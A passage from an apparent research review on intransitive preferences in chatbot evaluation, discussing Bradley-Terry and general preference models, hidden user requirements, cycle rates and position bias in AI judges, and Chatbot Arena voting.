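Another setting made the weight of the cyclic term negative in every round, so the term favoured the response it would normally have counted against. The win rate was still 40.15 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary score also had more weight, but if the cyclic term had captured something important about preferences, reversing it should have lowered the win rate more.

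### The case for flexible models

Another kind of flexible model takes both responses together as input and predicts which one a judge will prefer. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, compared one with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, it scored 80.7 percent against the Bradley-Terry model's 74.2 with Gemma-2B-it, and 94.8 against 87.8 with LLaMA3-8B-it. Scores for ordinary chat differed by a point or less.

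The reasoning questions involve mathematics and code, where one response is usually right and the other wrong, so cycles are least plausible there. The model's advantage is more likely to arise because reading two solutions side by side makes it easier to spot where they diverge. If the advantage came from cyclic preferences, we would expect it to be larger in open-ended conversation.

Ye and colleagues also note that Bradley-Terry models typically predict about 70 percent of choices correctly, and suggest that human preferences may be too complicated for them. Inconsistent judges could also keep accuracy this low. The chatbot users described in the previous section repeated only 68 percent of their choices after three days. If independent slips explain the choices they changed, even a perfect model of their preferences would predict only about 80 percent of their choices.

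Flexible models are useful even if individual preferences are transitive. Ye and colleagues emphasise that a population's preferences can be cyclic even when no member's are. Win rates can also have a cyclic component without forming a cycle, and a model that can represent this component can fit them with less distortion. The general preference model includes Bradley-Terry as a special case, so it can still learn ordinary scores when those are enough.

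Unlike models that read two responses together, it always gives consistent answers when the order of the responses is reversed, and it needs to process each response only once. Comparing every pair among 100 responses therefore takes 100 runs of the language model instead of at least 4,950.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues from the example of the board game Stratego. Most pieces follow a strict order of rank, but a marshal beats a miner, a miner defuses a mine, and a mine destroys a marshal. The paper hypothesizes that preferences over chatbot responses work similarly, with general quality providing the ranks and features such as brevity or style creating the loops. But a loop involving brevity could also arise because some users want short answers and others do not.

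Separate scores for each criterion would handle that case, but Zhang and colleagues object that these usually require annotators to rate every criterion, and that adding the scores together still produces a ranking. Their own model can learn from ordinary comparisons, which is useful when the criterion wasn't recorded, but it can lead to poor responses when the criterion matters. In the example with honesty and helpfulness, a Nash solution would give A, B and C a third of the time each, but a user who cares only about honesty should always get C, and one who cares only about helpfulness should always get B.

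## Experiments that change what the user asked for

Zhang and colleagues made cycles by switching the criterion between comparisons. A change in what the user needs can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose three people ask a chatbot, "How do vaccines work?" One is a seven-year-old child, one is a nursing student, and one has 30 seconds before a meeting. There are three possible answers:

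- Answer A is a story in which the body's guards study a picture of a burglar.
- Answer B is two pages on antigens, antibodies and memory cells.
- Answer C is one sentence: a vaccine shows the immune system a harmless version of a germ, so the body can fight the real one faster.

Each person compares one pair.

| User | Full ranking | Comparison made |
|---|---|---|
| Child | A, C, B | A over B |
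| Nursing student | B, C, A | B over C |
| Person with 30 seconds | C, A, B | C over A |

A dataset that records only the question, the answers and the winners now contains a cycle, although each user has a perfectly good ranking.

The majority has one too. If all three users had judged every pair, C would have beaten both other answers by two votes to one, and A would have beaten B by the same margin. The cycle depends on which user happened to judge which pair. If each pair goes to one of the three users at random, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

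(2/3)(1/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/3)(1/3) = 6/27, or 22 percent

A single judge with the ranking C, A, B and an error rate of one in three would produce cycles equally often. A researcher who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell unrecorded requirements from carelessness. Showing each user the same pair again would help, because the nursing student would keep choosing B over C.

### Where the requirement is written down

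A requirement may be in the prompt, somewhere else in the system, or only in the user's head.

If the child's parent types "Explain to a seven-year-old how vaccines work", the prompt contains the requirement, so a researcher who groups comparisons by prompt will never combine the child's choice with the nursing student's. A developer can also turn the prompt into a fixed standard. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had a language model write a weighted checklist for each prompt before it saw any responses. They added small programs to check explicit limits, such as a word count, and combined the results with an overall rating into one score per response. Both AI judges they tried improved most on the RewardBench 2 questions that test precise instructions, where one judge rose from 34.4 to 53.8 percent.

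Scores from one checklist cannot form a cycle. But if the prompt is only "How do vaccines work?", the checklist's writer has to assume a particular reader, and the same answer will rank first whether the user is a child or a nursing student.

The requirement may instead be in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), an earlier message or a user profile. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 test cases built from conversations with a Chinese AI assistant that users had marked as unsatisfactory. In 63 percent of the cases, other messages came before the one being answered. The most common faults were excessive length, misread intentions and incomplete work, which together made up 64 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for factual errors. These figures come from selected complaints, but they suggest that users often object to an answer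 because it doesn't suit them.

Hong and colleagues also had human reviewers choose between responses. The reviewers read the conversation but not the user's profile, so a requirement that appeared only in the profile could not affect their choices. But Hong and colleagues' AI evaluator uses the profile when it estimates how satisfied the user would be.

However, a stored preference doesn't determine what the user needs today. *PairPref* (2026) gives a chatbot the same request, stored preference and four candidate replies in two situations, one where it should follow the preference and one where it should set the preference aside. The nursing student might have a stored preference for full detail but want only one sentence while walking into an exam.

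When a user doesn't state a requirement, judges have to guess it, and they may guess differently. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested this by supplementing vague queries with invented follow-up questions and answers about what the user wanted. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases the added context reversed which of two chatbots ranked higher. If conflicting guesses about the user caused most disagreement, the rise would probably have been larger, although the added details may have left other requirements unstated.

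### Pairs built to reverse

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested how well models follow an added requirement. They built a dataset in which every prompt has two responses and two contexts, and each context makes a different response better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. The two contexts are a student writing for a nutrition class and a student preparing for a business competition.

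Each context comes in two versions: a scenario like these, which only implies what matters, and a short criterion that states it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the responses and contexts and filtered out unclear cases, leaving about 10,000 matched pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 examples of each version without seeing the labels, and their judgments matched 95 percent of the labels for scenarios and 97 percent for criteria.

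| Model | No context | Scenario | Named criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (reward model) | 52.3% | 77.3% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6% | 81.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| The same Mistral model after training on these pairs | 51.1% | 96.2% | 98.5% |

Without context, no model can do much better than 50 percent, because each response is right half the time. A judge that followed the scenario in half of the cases and ignored it in the rest would score about 75 percent, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8 percent. Models did much better when the context named the criterion, so much of the difficulty was in working out what the person in the scenario needed.

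The trained model scored 96.2 percent partly because its training examples were made the same way as the test examples. On a separate dataset of prompts paired with different system prompts, training raised its accuracy from 67.9 to 78.7 percent.

Pitis and colleagues also tried unmistakable instructions, telling the models to look for bad examples and give poor responses higher ratings. A model that followed these instructions would disagree with most of the original choices. UltraRM still agreed with 71.9 percent of votes from Chatbot Arena, only slightly less than the 77.1 percent with no instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0 to 39.3 percent.

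The trained Mistral model is a reward model that scores one response at a time, taking the context into account. Such models can remove an apparent cycle. Given a description of each user, the Mistral model could reproduce all three choices about vaccines.

The trained model could also match a user's preferences without being given a description of the user, if one could be inferred from earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with GPT-4 Turbo's help and had it choose responses as each user. With no information about the user, the trained model agreed with one profile's choices 78 percent of the time and another's only 31 percent, so its default assumptions suited some users and contradicted others. Average agreement rose from 52.8 percent to 76.2 percent when GPT-4 Turbo first inferred a profile from 32 of the user's choices, close to the 80.3 percent achieved with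 the true profile. Real users' choices are probably less consistent than those of a language model playing a role.

Later work is less encouraging about whether models learn a user's preferences from such histories. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a user's past comparisons, then swapped the labels so that the user's chosen responses appeared as rejected. The swapped history should describe someone with the opposite tastes, yet 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same.

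Some responses are better for almost everyone, so not every prediction should change. But that cannot explain the result on one dataset, where the models' training accuracy was about 50 percent without the history and over 97 percent with it. The models clearly used the history, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they relied on clues such as which questions the user had asked. The researchers got better results by adjusting a few of the model's weights for each user. In general, a reward model that receives the requirement may still not follow it, and you can't detect the problem from its accuracy alone.

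### Coding answers judged for different users

*Vibe-testing* means trying out AI models informally on one's own tasks. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 mostly technical people, 82 percent of whom had done it. The researchers then automated the practice with four invented users: a beginner who wants code "very clear and well-explained", an intermediate learner, an AI researcher, and an advanced developer who wants concise solutions. AI judges compared two models' answers to 100 programming problems on behalf of each user, both for the original prompts and for versions rewritten to suit that user.

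| GPT-5.1's win rate | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against GPT-OSS-20B, original prompts | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Against GPT-OSS-20B, personalised prompts | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| Against GPT-4o, original prompts | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Against GPT-4o, personalised prompts | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

The rows for original prompts matter most for cycles because only the user changes in them. GPT-5.1 won 3 percent of comparisons against GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner and 91 percent for the advanced developer, so at least 88 percent of the verdicts differed between the two users. Both models' code passed the tests on more than 90 percent of problems, so the verdicts mostly depended on presentation. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its solutions as a tutor would.

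Personalising the prompt changes the question, and the models then write new answers. Itzhak and colleagues tested four pairs of models with four users each. Personalising reversed the preference in five of the 16 combinations, and in three more it turned a nearly even split into a win rate of at least 90 percent. Rewording the prompt without adding anything about the user reversed none of the clear preferences. Even adding a short phrase, such as a request for a "simple" function, raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 3 to 16 percent.

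All of these figures come from AI judges, two of which also competed against each other. Leaving out those two judges' votes changed the 3 and 91 percent only to 7 and 88 percent. Six graduate students also compared answers to 32 items, chosen partly because the AI judges largely agreed on them. On original prompts, the students matched the AI judges 89 percent of the time. On personalised prompts, they matched the AI judges only 50 percent of the time and one another 40 percent, based on just eight items. There is therefore some human support for the reversals between users on the original prompts, but not yet for those caused by personalising the prompt.

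The students' check also left out GPT-OSS-20B, the model involved in the largest reversal. The students were judging for an imaginary user whose needs they had read about, which probably gave those needs more weight than they would have for someone judging an answer for themselves. A profile based on a real YouTube channel for experienced programmers suggests that labels such as "advanced" can be misleading. GPT-5.1 won only 28 percent of its comparisons for that profile on 25 original prompts, because the channel's maker valued simple, tutorial-style explanations.

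### What a reward model learns when the requirement is missing

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model *hidden context*. It includes the user's requirement, the judge's identity, the criterion and even random error. If u(A, z) is the value of response A in context z, the data contain only an average over contexts:

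P(A beats B) = the share of contexts z in which u(A, z) > u(B, z), counting ties as half

They prove that when context is hidden, ranking responses by overall win rate, as Bradley-Terry scores do, amounts to a *Borda count*. This voting rule gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. For the answers about vaccines, the points are as follows:

| User | A (story) | B (two pages) | C (one sentence) |
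|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nursing student | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Person with 30 seconds | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Each answer is in six comparisons, two for each user, so the totals correspond to average win rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. The reward model scores C highest, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that score will give everyone the single sentence. The person in a hurry gets their favourite, and the other two users get their second choice.

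The proof assumes complete data, unrestricted scores, and the same mix of users judging every pair. The original dataset about vaccines breaks the last assumption because each user judged a different pair. In that dataset, each answer wins one comparison and loses one, so the reward model scores all three equally and misses the majority's preference for C.

Averaging also discards how much each user cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information gives 20 points of benefit to the fifth of users who need it and takes one point from everyone else. It then helps by 3.2 points on average, but it loses 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor answers without it. Siththaranjan and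 colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

The researchers then looked for hidden context in a real dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Their method estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one number, and measures how much of the variation in scores the response explains. In one version, the response explained 89 percent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the researchers combined the data without recording the criterion. In another version, the corresponding figures were 63, 53 and 41 percent.

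Siththaranjan and colleagues gave reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful response higher in 4 percent of cases, and the one trained on the mixed labels did so in 25 percent. The method can therefore detect that something is missing. But it treats a changed requirement, a disagreement between annotators and a mistake as the same kind of variation, so it cannot show which of them would explain a cycle.

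Recording the context doesn't guarantee transitive preferences either. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that the majority preferences of people in the same context, such as three nursing students, can still be cyclic. Ma and colleagues therefore allow cycles within each context and look for a separate Nash solution for each one, instead of fitting scores.

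### From reversed pairs to cycles

A changed requirement can create an apparent cycle only if it reverses at least one preference. These experiments show that requirements can easily do this, but one reversed pair is not enough. The child and the person in a hurry disagree only about A against C. Both put B last, so B loses both its comparisons however a researcher mixes their choices, and there is no cycle. The nursing student and the person in a hurry disagree about two pairs, A against B and B against C, so they can produce the cycle without the child.

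Two users with different rankings can produce a cycle only if they disagree about at least two of the three pairs. When they do, and one kind of user supplies a random share q of the comparisons while the other supplies the rest, the chance of a cycle is q(1 − q). If nursing students supplied 10 percent of the comparisons and people in a hurry supplied 90 percent, 9 percent of such triads would be cyclic.

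This formula requires complete triads, which the experiments above lack. Pitis and colleagues have only two responses per prompt, selected because the preference between them reverses. Itzhak and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o, but did not compare those two with each other. On the original prompts, the AI researcher's verdicts favoured GPT-OSS-20B over GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 over GPT-4o. A user with these verdicts who also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-OSS-20B would have a cyclic preference between the models, but the study cannot show whether any of its four users did.

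The requirement behind an ordinary vote is usually unknown. For 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a likely criterion from the prompt and the two responses. Adding this criterion raised UltraRM's agreement with the voters only from 77.1 to 78.7 percent. Agreement reached 85.8 percent when GPT-4 was also shown which response the voter had chosen. The smaller gain may understate how much unrecorded requirements matter, because GPT-4 may have inferred the wrong criteria. The larger gain probably overstates it, because GPT-4 can produce a plausible requirement for almost any choice it is shown, even a mistaken one.

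## Tests of AI judges under fixed instructions

An AI judge can compare every pair in a triad under the same instructions. Each comparison starts afresh, so the judge cannot revise its standard as it goes along or repeat an earlier choice from memory. Repeated comparisons are also cheap, so it is easy to collect the complete triads that most human datasets lack.

A person who repeats a cycle many times has probably shown a stable preference, but an AI judge that does so may only be reacting in the same way to an irrelevant detail of the wording. Researchers usually set a judge's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, so the same prompt nearly always gets the same verdict. A better check than repetition is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as which response comes first, and see whether the cycle remains.

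### Cycles on AlpacaEval

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They asked the models for the best output "from a human perspective", based on quality and relevance. This criterion was broad, but its wording never changed.

Xu and colleagues recorded the probability the judge gave to each response, twice in each order, and averaged the four numbers. If a judge gives A 90 percent when A comes first and 20 percent when A comes second, the average is 55 percent and A wins. Averages between 47.5 and 52.5 percent counted as ties. Allowing ties makes 14 inconsistent patterns possible, only two of which are cycles. The paper also gives results without the tie range, where almost all the inconsistencies are cycles.

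| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, all violations | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

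Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker judge is less transitive holds only if ties count. The percentages in the table imply 43 cycles for GPT-4-Turbo and 42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, each out of 3,220 triads.

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced so many ties because it mostly chose responses by their position. For more than 96 percent of instructions, reversing the order of the responses changed at least one of its three verdicts, and averaging the results from both orders then left those verdicts near 50 percent. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, determined the remaining preferences. A judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good.

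Position also accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles in the last row of the table, where the three chatbots were most alike. For 217 instructions, all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the responses changed, and only one of those instructions produced a cycle. The other 22 cycles came from the 588 instructions on which at least one verdict changed. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias cannot be the only cause, and that the judge's unstated criteria may work like rock-paper-scissors when responses are similar. In this group of chatbots, the only evidence for that argument is the one instruction that produced a cycle with unchanged verdicts.

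Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing raised the number of instructions with three stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47.

Xu and colleagues then combined the verdicts on all instructions into win rates for 20 chatbots and found no cycle among them. When they used one verdict per pair, with the order of the two answers chosen at random, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over both orders removed that cycle.

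The win rates still had a cyclic component. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore predict a 68 percent win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72 percent.

Small discrepancies like this matter in AlpacaEval because it ranks chatbots by their win rates against a single baseline chatbot. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn. Only 20 percent of chatbots kept the same rank throughout, and any two of the resulting rankings agreed on an average of 61 percent of positions. These changes in rank are a good reason to compare every chatbot with every other, as Xu and colleagues recommend, but they aren't evidence of cyclic preferences between responses. As the example from Munos and colleagues showed, chatbots' win rates can form a cycle even when the judge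 gives each response a fixed score.

### What the published rates count

Other studies report much higher rates, partly because they count different things. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, researchers asked three AI judges which of two long answers was better, meaning the one people would prefer. They asked each judge three times per pair and took the majority verdict. The cycle rate was 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

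The published rates may not be percentages of all triads. If B beats both A and C, comparing A with C cannot complete a cycle, and the paper classes the triad as "not testable". The same would apply if B lost to both. If the researchers left such triads out of the total, they kept every cycle but only the rankings with B in the middle, which are a third of all rankings if the labels are arbitrary. A judge choosing at random would then have a cycle rate of 50 percent instead of 25. Under these assumptions, the three published rates correspond to about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent of all triads.

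The paper reports no such test of its 1.3 million human preferences. These come mainly from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset counts a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Like labels derived from ratings, preferences defined this way cannot form a cycle, so they could not have failed the test.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published figure, 67.96 percent, for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval. This is a percentage of responses, not triads. The calculation represents each comparison as an arrow from the losing response to the winner, or as arrows both ways if the verdict changes with the order in which the two responses are shown. A response counts towards the figure if it belongs to a cluster of three or more in which the arrows lead from any response to any other, unless every pair in the cluster is tied.

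This measure can be very high when cycles are rare. Suppose a judge ranks 14 responses perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. All 14 responses then count, although only 12 of the 364 triads are cyclic. A judge can also reach 100 percent without producing any cycles if it calls each response equal to its neighbours in the ranking and judges every other pair correctly.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often sets of four or five responses contained at least one inconsistent triad, including inconsistencies that involve ties. For GPT-4o, the rates were 11.7 percent of sets of four and 24.3 percent of sets of five. These sets contain four and ten triads respectively, so if the inconsistencies were independent, both rates would correspond to about 3 percent of triads.

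| Study | Judge | Percentage of what | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triads | Cycles | 0.2–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triads | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 4.0–8.4% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Triads classed as testable | Cycles | 4.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sets of five responses | Any cycle or inconsistent tie | 24.3% |
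| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses | Belonging to a cluster | 68.0% |

The difference between 0.2 and 68 percent therefore says little about which judge is more consistent.

### Ties and close pairs

Wang and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, record a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. Position bias therefore produces ties, which can lead to violations of transitivity. Suppose a judge favours whichever response comes first unless the other is clearly better. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, both pairs count as ties, but the judge may still prefer A to C in either order, which makes the triad inconsistent but not cyclic.

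Wang and colleagues found that most violations involved ties, and Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, put the share in that study at 85 to 90 percent. Wang and colleagues had originally recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders differed. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie across both orders and took the most probable outcome, the violation rate for sets of four fell from 11.7 to 2.8 percent with GPT-4o, and from 32.4 to 8.1 percent with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Since the judges and responses were the same, the original rule for combining verdicts had produced most of the inconsistency.

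Brocai and Becker tested six fairly small judges on texts written by people rather than chatbots. For 200 school texts, the judges answered the same question as the teachers who had compared them: "Which text is easier for students to understand?" For 200 student essays, they judged overall quality, with instructions to consider argument, evidence, organisation, vocabulary and grammar. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order again counted as a tie.

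The proportion of cyclic triads rounded to 0.0 percent in all 12 combinations of judge and text type. Between 3.6 and 29.3 percent of triads had two ties and one preference, and in up to 4.9 percent, two preferences implied a third but the remaining comparison was a tie. The test was strict, because it counted a cycle only if all six verdicts supported it. The low rate of cycles agrees with the result for GPT-4-Turbo, which produced only one cycle among the 217 instructions on which its verdicts were stable.

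The ties were mostly between texts that people had rated similarly. Among the school texts, for example, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66 percent of pairs in the quarter with the closest ratings, and for 96 percent in the quarter with ratings furthest apart. Across the 12 combinations, violations were more common where verdicts changed with order more often (a correlation of 0.93).

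Brocai and Becker argue that such violations are a poor guide to how well a judge ranks texts. Gemma-3-4B kept the same verdict for only 22 percent of pairs of school texts, and 27 percent of its triads were inconsistent. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 78 percent and 11 percent. But the two models' rankings agreed with the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. This was because Gemma's verdicts on clearly different texts were enough to put most of the texts in order.

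These texts probably differed more in quality than three good chatbot responses to the same question would. Xu and colleagues found the most cycles when the chatbots were evenly matched, so the absence of cycles among these texts may not fully carry over to such responses.

### A vague criterion and a specific one

If cycles arise because "better overall" lets the judge focus on different qualities in different comparisons, a more specific criterion should reduce them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared the two kinds of criterion on responses from UltraFeedback, the dataset behind CyclicPreference. They counted a case as intransitive when the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, which may include cases where A and C tied.

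| Judge | Overall quality | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 6.0% |

Both judges committed about a fifth fewer violations under the specific criterion than under the broad one. Taken at face value, this means that vagueness accounts for only about a fifth of the violations under the broad criterion.

Even that fifth is uncertain, because Tripathi and colleagues give neither the number of triads nor a significance test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level, they would have needed about 2,600 independent triads per criterion for the smaller judge and 3,900 for the larger one. Comparing both criteria on the same triads could reduce those numbers. Both judges improved, but this is only modest support because they come from the same family of models and judged responses from the same dataset.

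Even if the difference is real, it may arise because it is easier to judge whether a response followed an instruction than to judge its overall quality, rather than because of vagueness. By the formula for chance cycles, a fall in the error rate from 12.3 to 9.4 percent would be enough to produce the smaller judge's improvement, even if its underlying preferences were transitive throughout.

Naming a criterion also doesn't ensure that the judge applies it. In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues told four judges to consider only whether responses met formatting requirements. Both responses in each pair met all of them, but the researchers had rewritten one to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when comparing them directly. Style can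 sway human annotators in a similar way.

In a second comparison of this kind, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction and gave it to the judge along with the responses. The number of violations fell from 68 to 64 out of 805, but the number of cycles stayed at 23. When the judge also had to explain its reasoning, the checklist raised the number of cycles from 47 to 52. Brocai and Becker's results also give no sign that a more specific criterion reduces cycles, because neither their narrow question about readability nor their broad one about essay quality produced a measurable number of them.

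The evidence that vague criteria cause cycles in AI judges' preferences is therefore weak. In a stronger test, the judges would compare the same triads under "overall quality" and under several specific criteria, seeing every pair in both orders. Researchers could then check whether cycles under "overall quality" occur mainly where the specific criteria disagree.

### Several orderings in one model

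Ties and close pairs cannot explain all inconsistent choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), seven language models had to choose a winner every time, and some of their inconsistencies involved options that were far apart. The researchers chose 50 items for each of four tasks and asked which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four prompt wordings, both orders of each pair, and randomly assigned labels. The researchers sampled several answers at each model's default temperature, so repeated choices could differ.

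The researchers first tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Any single set of scores would imply this. They measured how far the models' win rates fell short of it and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets that followed a single ordering. In every combination of model and task they report, the shortfall was larger than error would explain, even with the prompt wording and order held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 to 9 percentage points.

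A judge with one fixed ranking can also fail this test, like the person in Birnbaum's example, so failing it does not establish a cycle. But some of the models' choices did form cycles. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of up to five orderings, drawn at random. Within an ordering, the choice follows Bradley-Terry scores, except that a coin flip sometimes decides it. They summarised the result as an *effective number* of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering accounts for every choice and 2 if two orderings are equally common.

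| Task | Models with more than one ordering | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 6 of 7 | 4.9 |
| Jokes | 5 of 7 | 3.5 |
| City populations | 4 of 7 | 4.9 |
| Half-lives | 4 of 7 | 4.5 |

Here "more than one" means an effective number above 1.5, and 19 of the 28 combinations had one. Four of the 28 estimates are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

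To check whether the extra orderings were fitting noise, the researchers repeatedly hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The model with several orderings usually predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

Several orderings can't be the whole explanation, because nine combinations failed the first test even though the fitted model had essentially one ordering for each. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excesses on half-lives (7.7 points), with an effective number of orderings of 1.00. Uneven or correlated errors could produce this result, but according to the paper, its analysis cannot fully separate correlated errors from several orderings.

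The factual tasks also show that a precise criterion does not guarantee a stable order. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings that together accounted for 41 percent of its choices, but 41st in its most common ordering. The question "Which city has the greater population?" does not involve priorities that could shift, so the researchers attribute such results to confusion about particular items. For moral dilemmas, they suggest that the orderings reflect different values.

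Even a good fit doesn't rule out cyclic preferences, because a judge that switches orderings at every comparison can make the same choices as one with a single cyclic preference and frequent errors. Birnbaum avoided this problem by assuming that preferences are stable within a session, but separate prompts to a language model have no equivalent of a session. Asking for all three comparisons in one conversation might serve as a session, but the model could then adjust later answers to match earlier ones.

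### From AI judges to people

Many causes of cycles in AI judges have no clear counterpart in people. The experienced assessors who compared web pages were consistent in over 99 percent of triads, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo chose mostly by position. GPT-4o, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 each matched 68 or 69 percent of the human labels in *LFQA-HP-1M*, but their cycle rates ranged from 4.7 to 15.3 percent. The human preferences were the same for all three, so they cannot explain that difference.

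Consistency in AI judges is also poor evidence that people's preferences are transitive. The researchers fitted several orderings to people's votes on the moral dilemmas and found three. The most common, with 59 percent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 percent, favoured law-abiding and high-status people, and the third had no clear interpretation. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which resembled the most common human one. Gemma 3 12B had about two, but neither matched either of the two main human orderings.

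An AI judge that imitated people perfectly would still imitate many people at once, because language models learn from text by millions of writers and developers often train them further on ratings from many annotators. If such a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it might have learned each preference from a different group of people whose own preferences were transitive. The cycle would then be closer to a majority cycle than to a cycle in any one person's preferences.

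AI judges can still help researchers decide which responses to show to people. Human comparisons are expensive and cycles may be rare, so it makes sense to start with triads where an AI judge's preferences stay cyclic when the order and wording change. Each person would then need to compare all three pairs at least twice. Estimating how common cycles are in general would require randomly chosen triads.

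## Votes on deployed chatbots

Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, has collected far more human judgements of chatbots than the studies described so far. But the voter, question, criterion and user requirement can all change from one vote to the next, unlike when an AI judge follows fixed instructions.

### How the site collects votes

On the website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any question, and two anonymous chatbots answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better chatbot, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals which chatbots they were only after the vote. The researchers explain that they ask for a simple choice because it would be hard to get so many people to follow one grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages.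 The researchers sorted the questions into 600 topics, and the largest topic accounted for only 1 percent of the questions.

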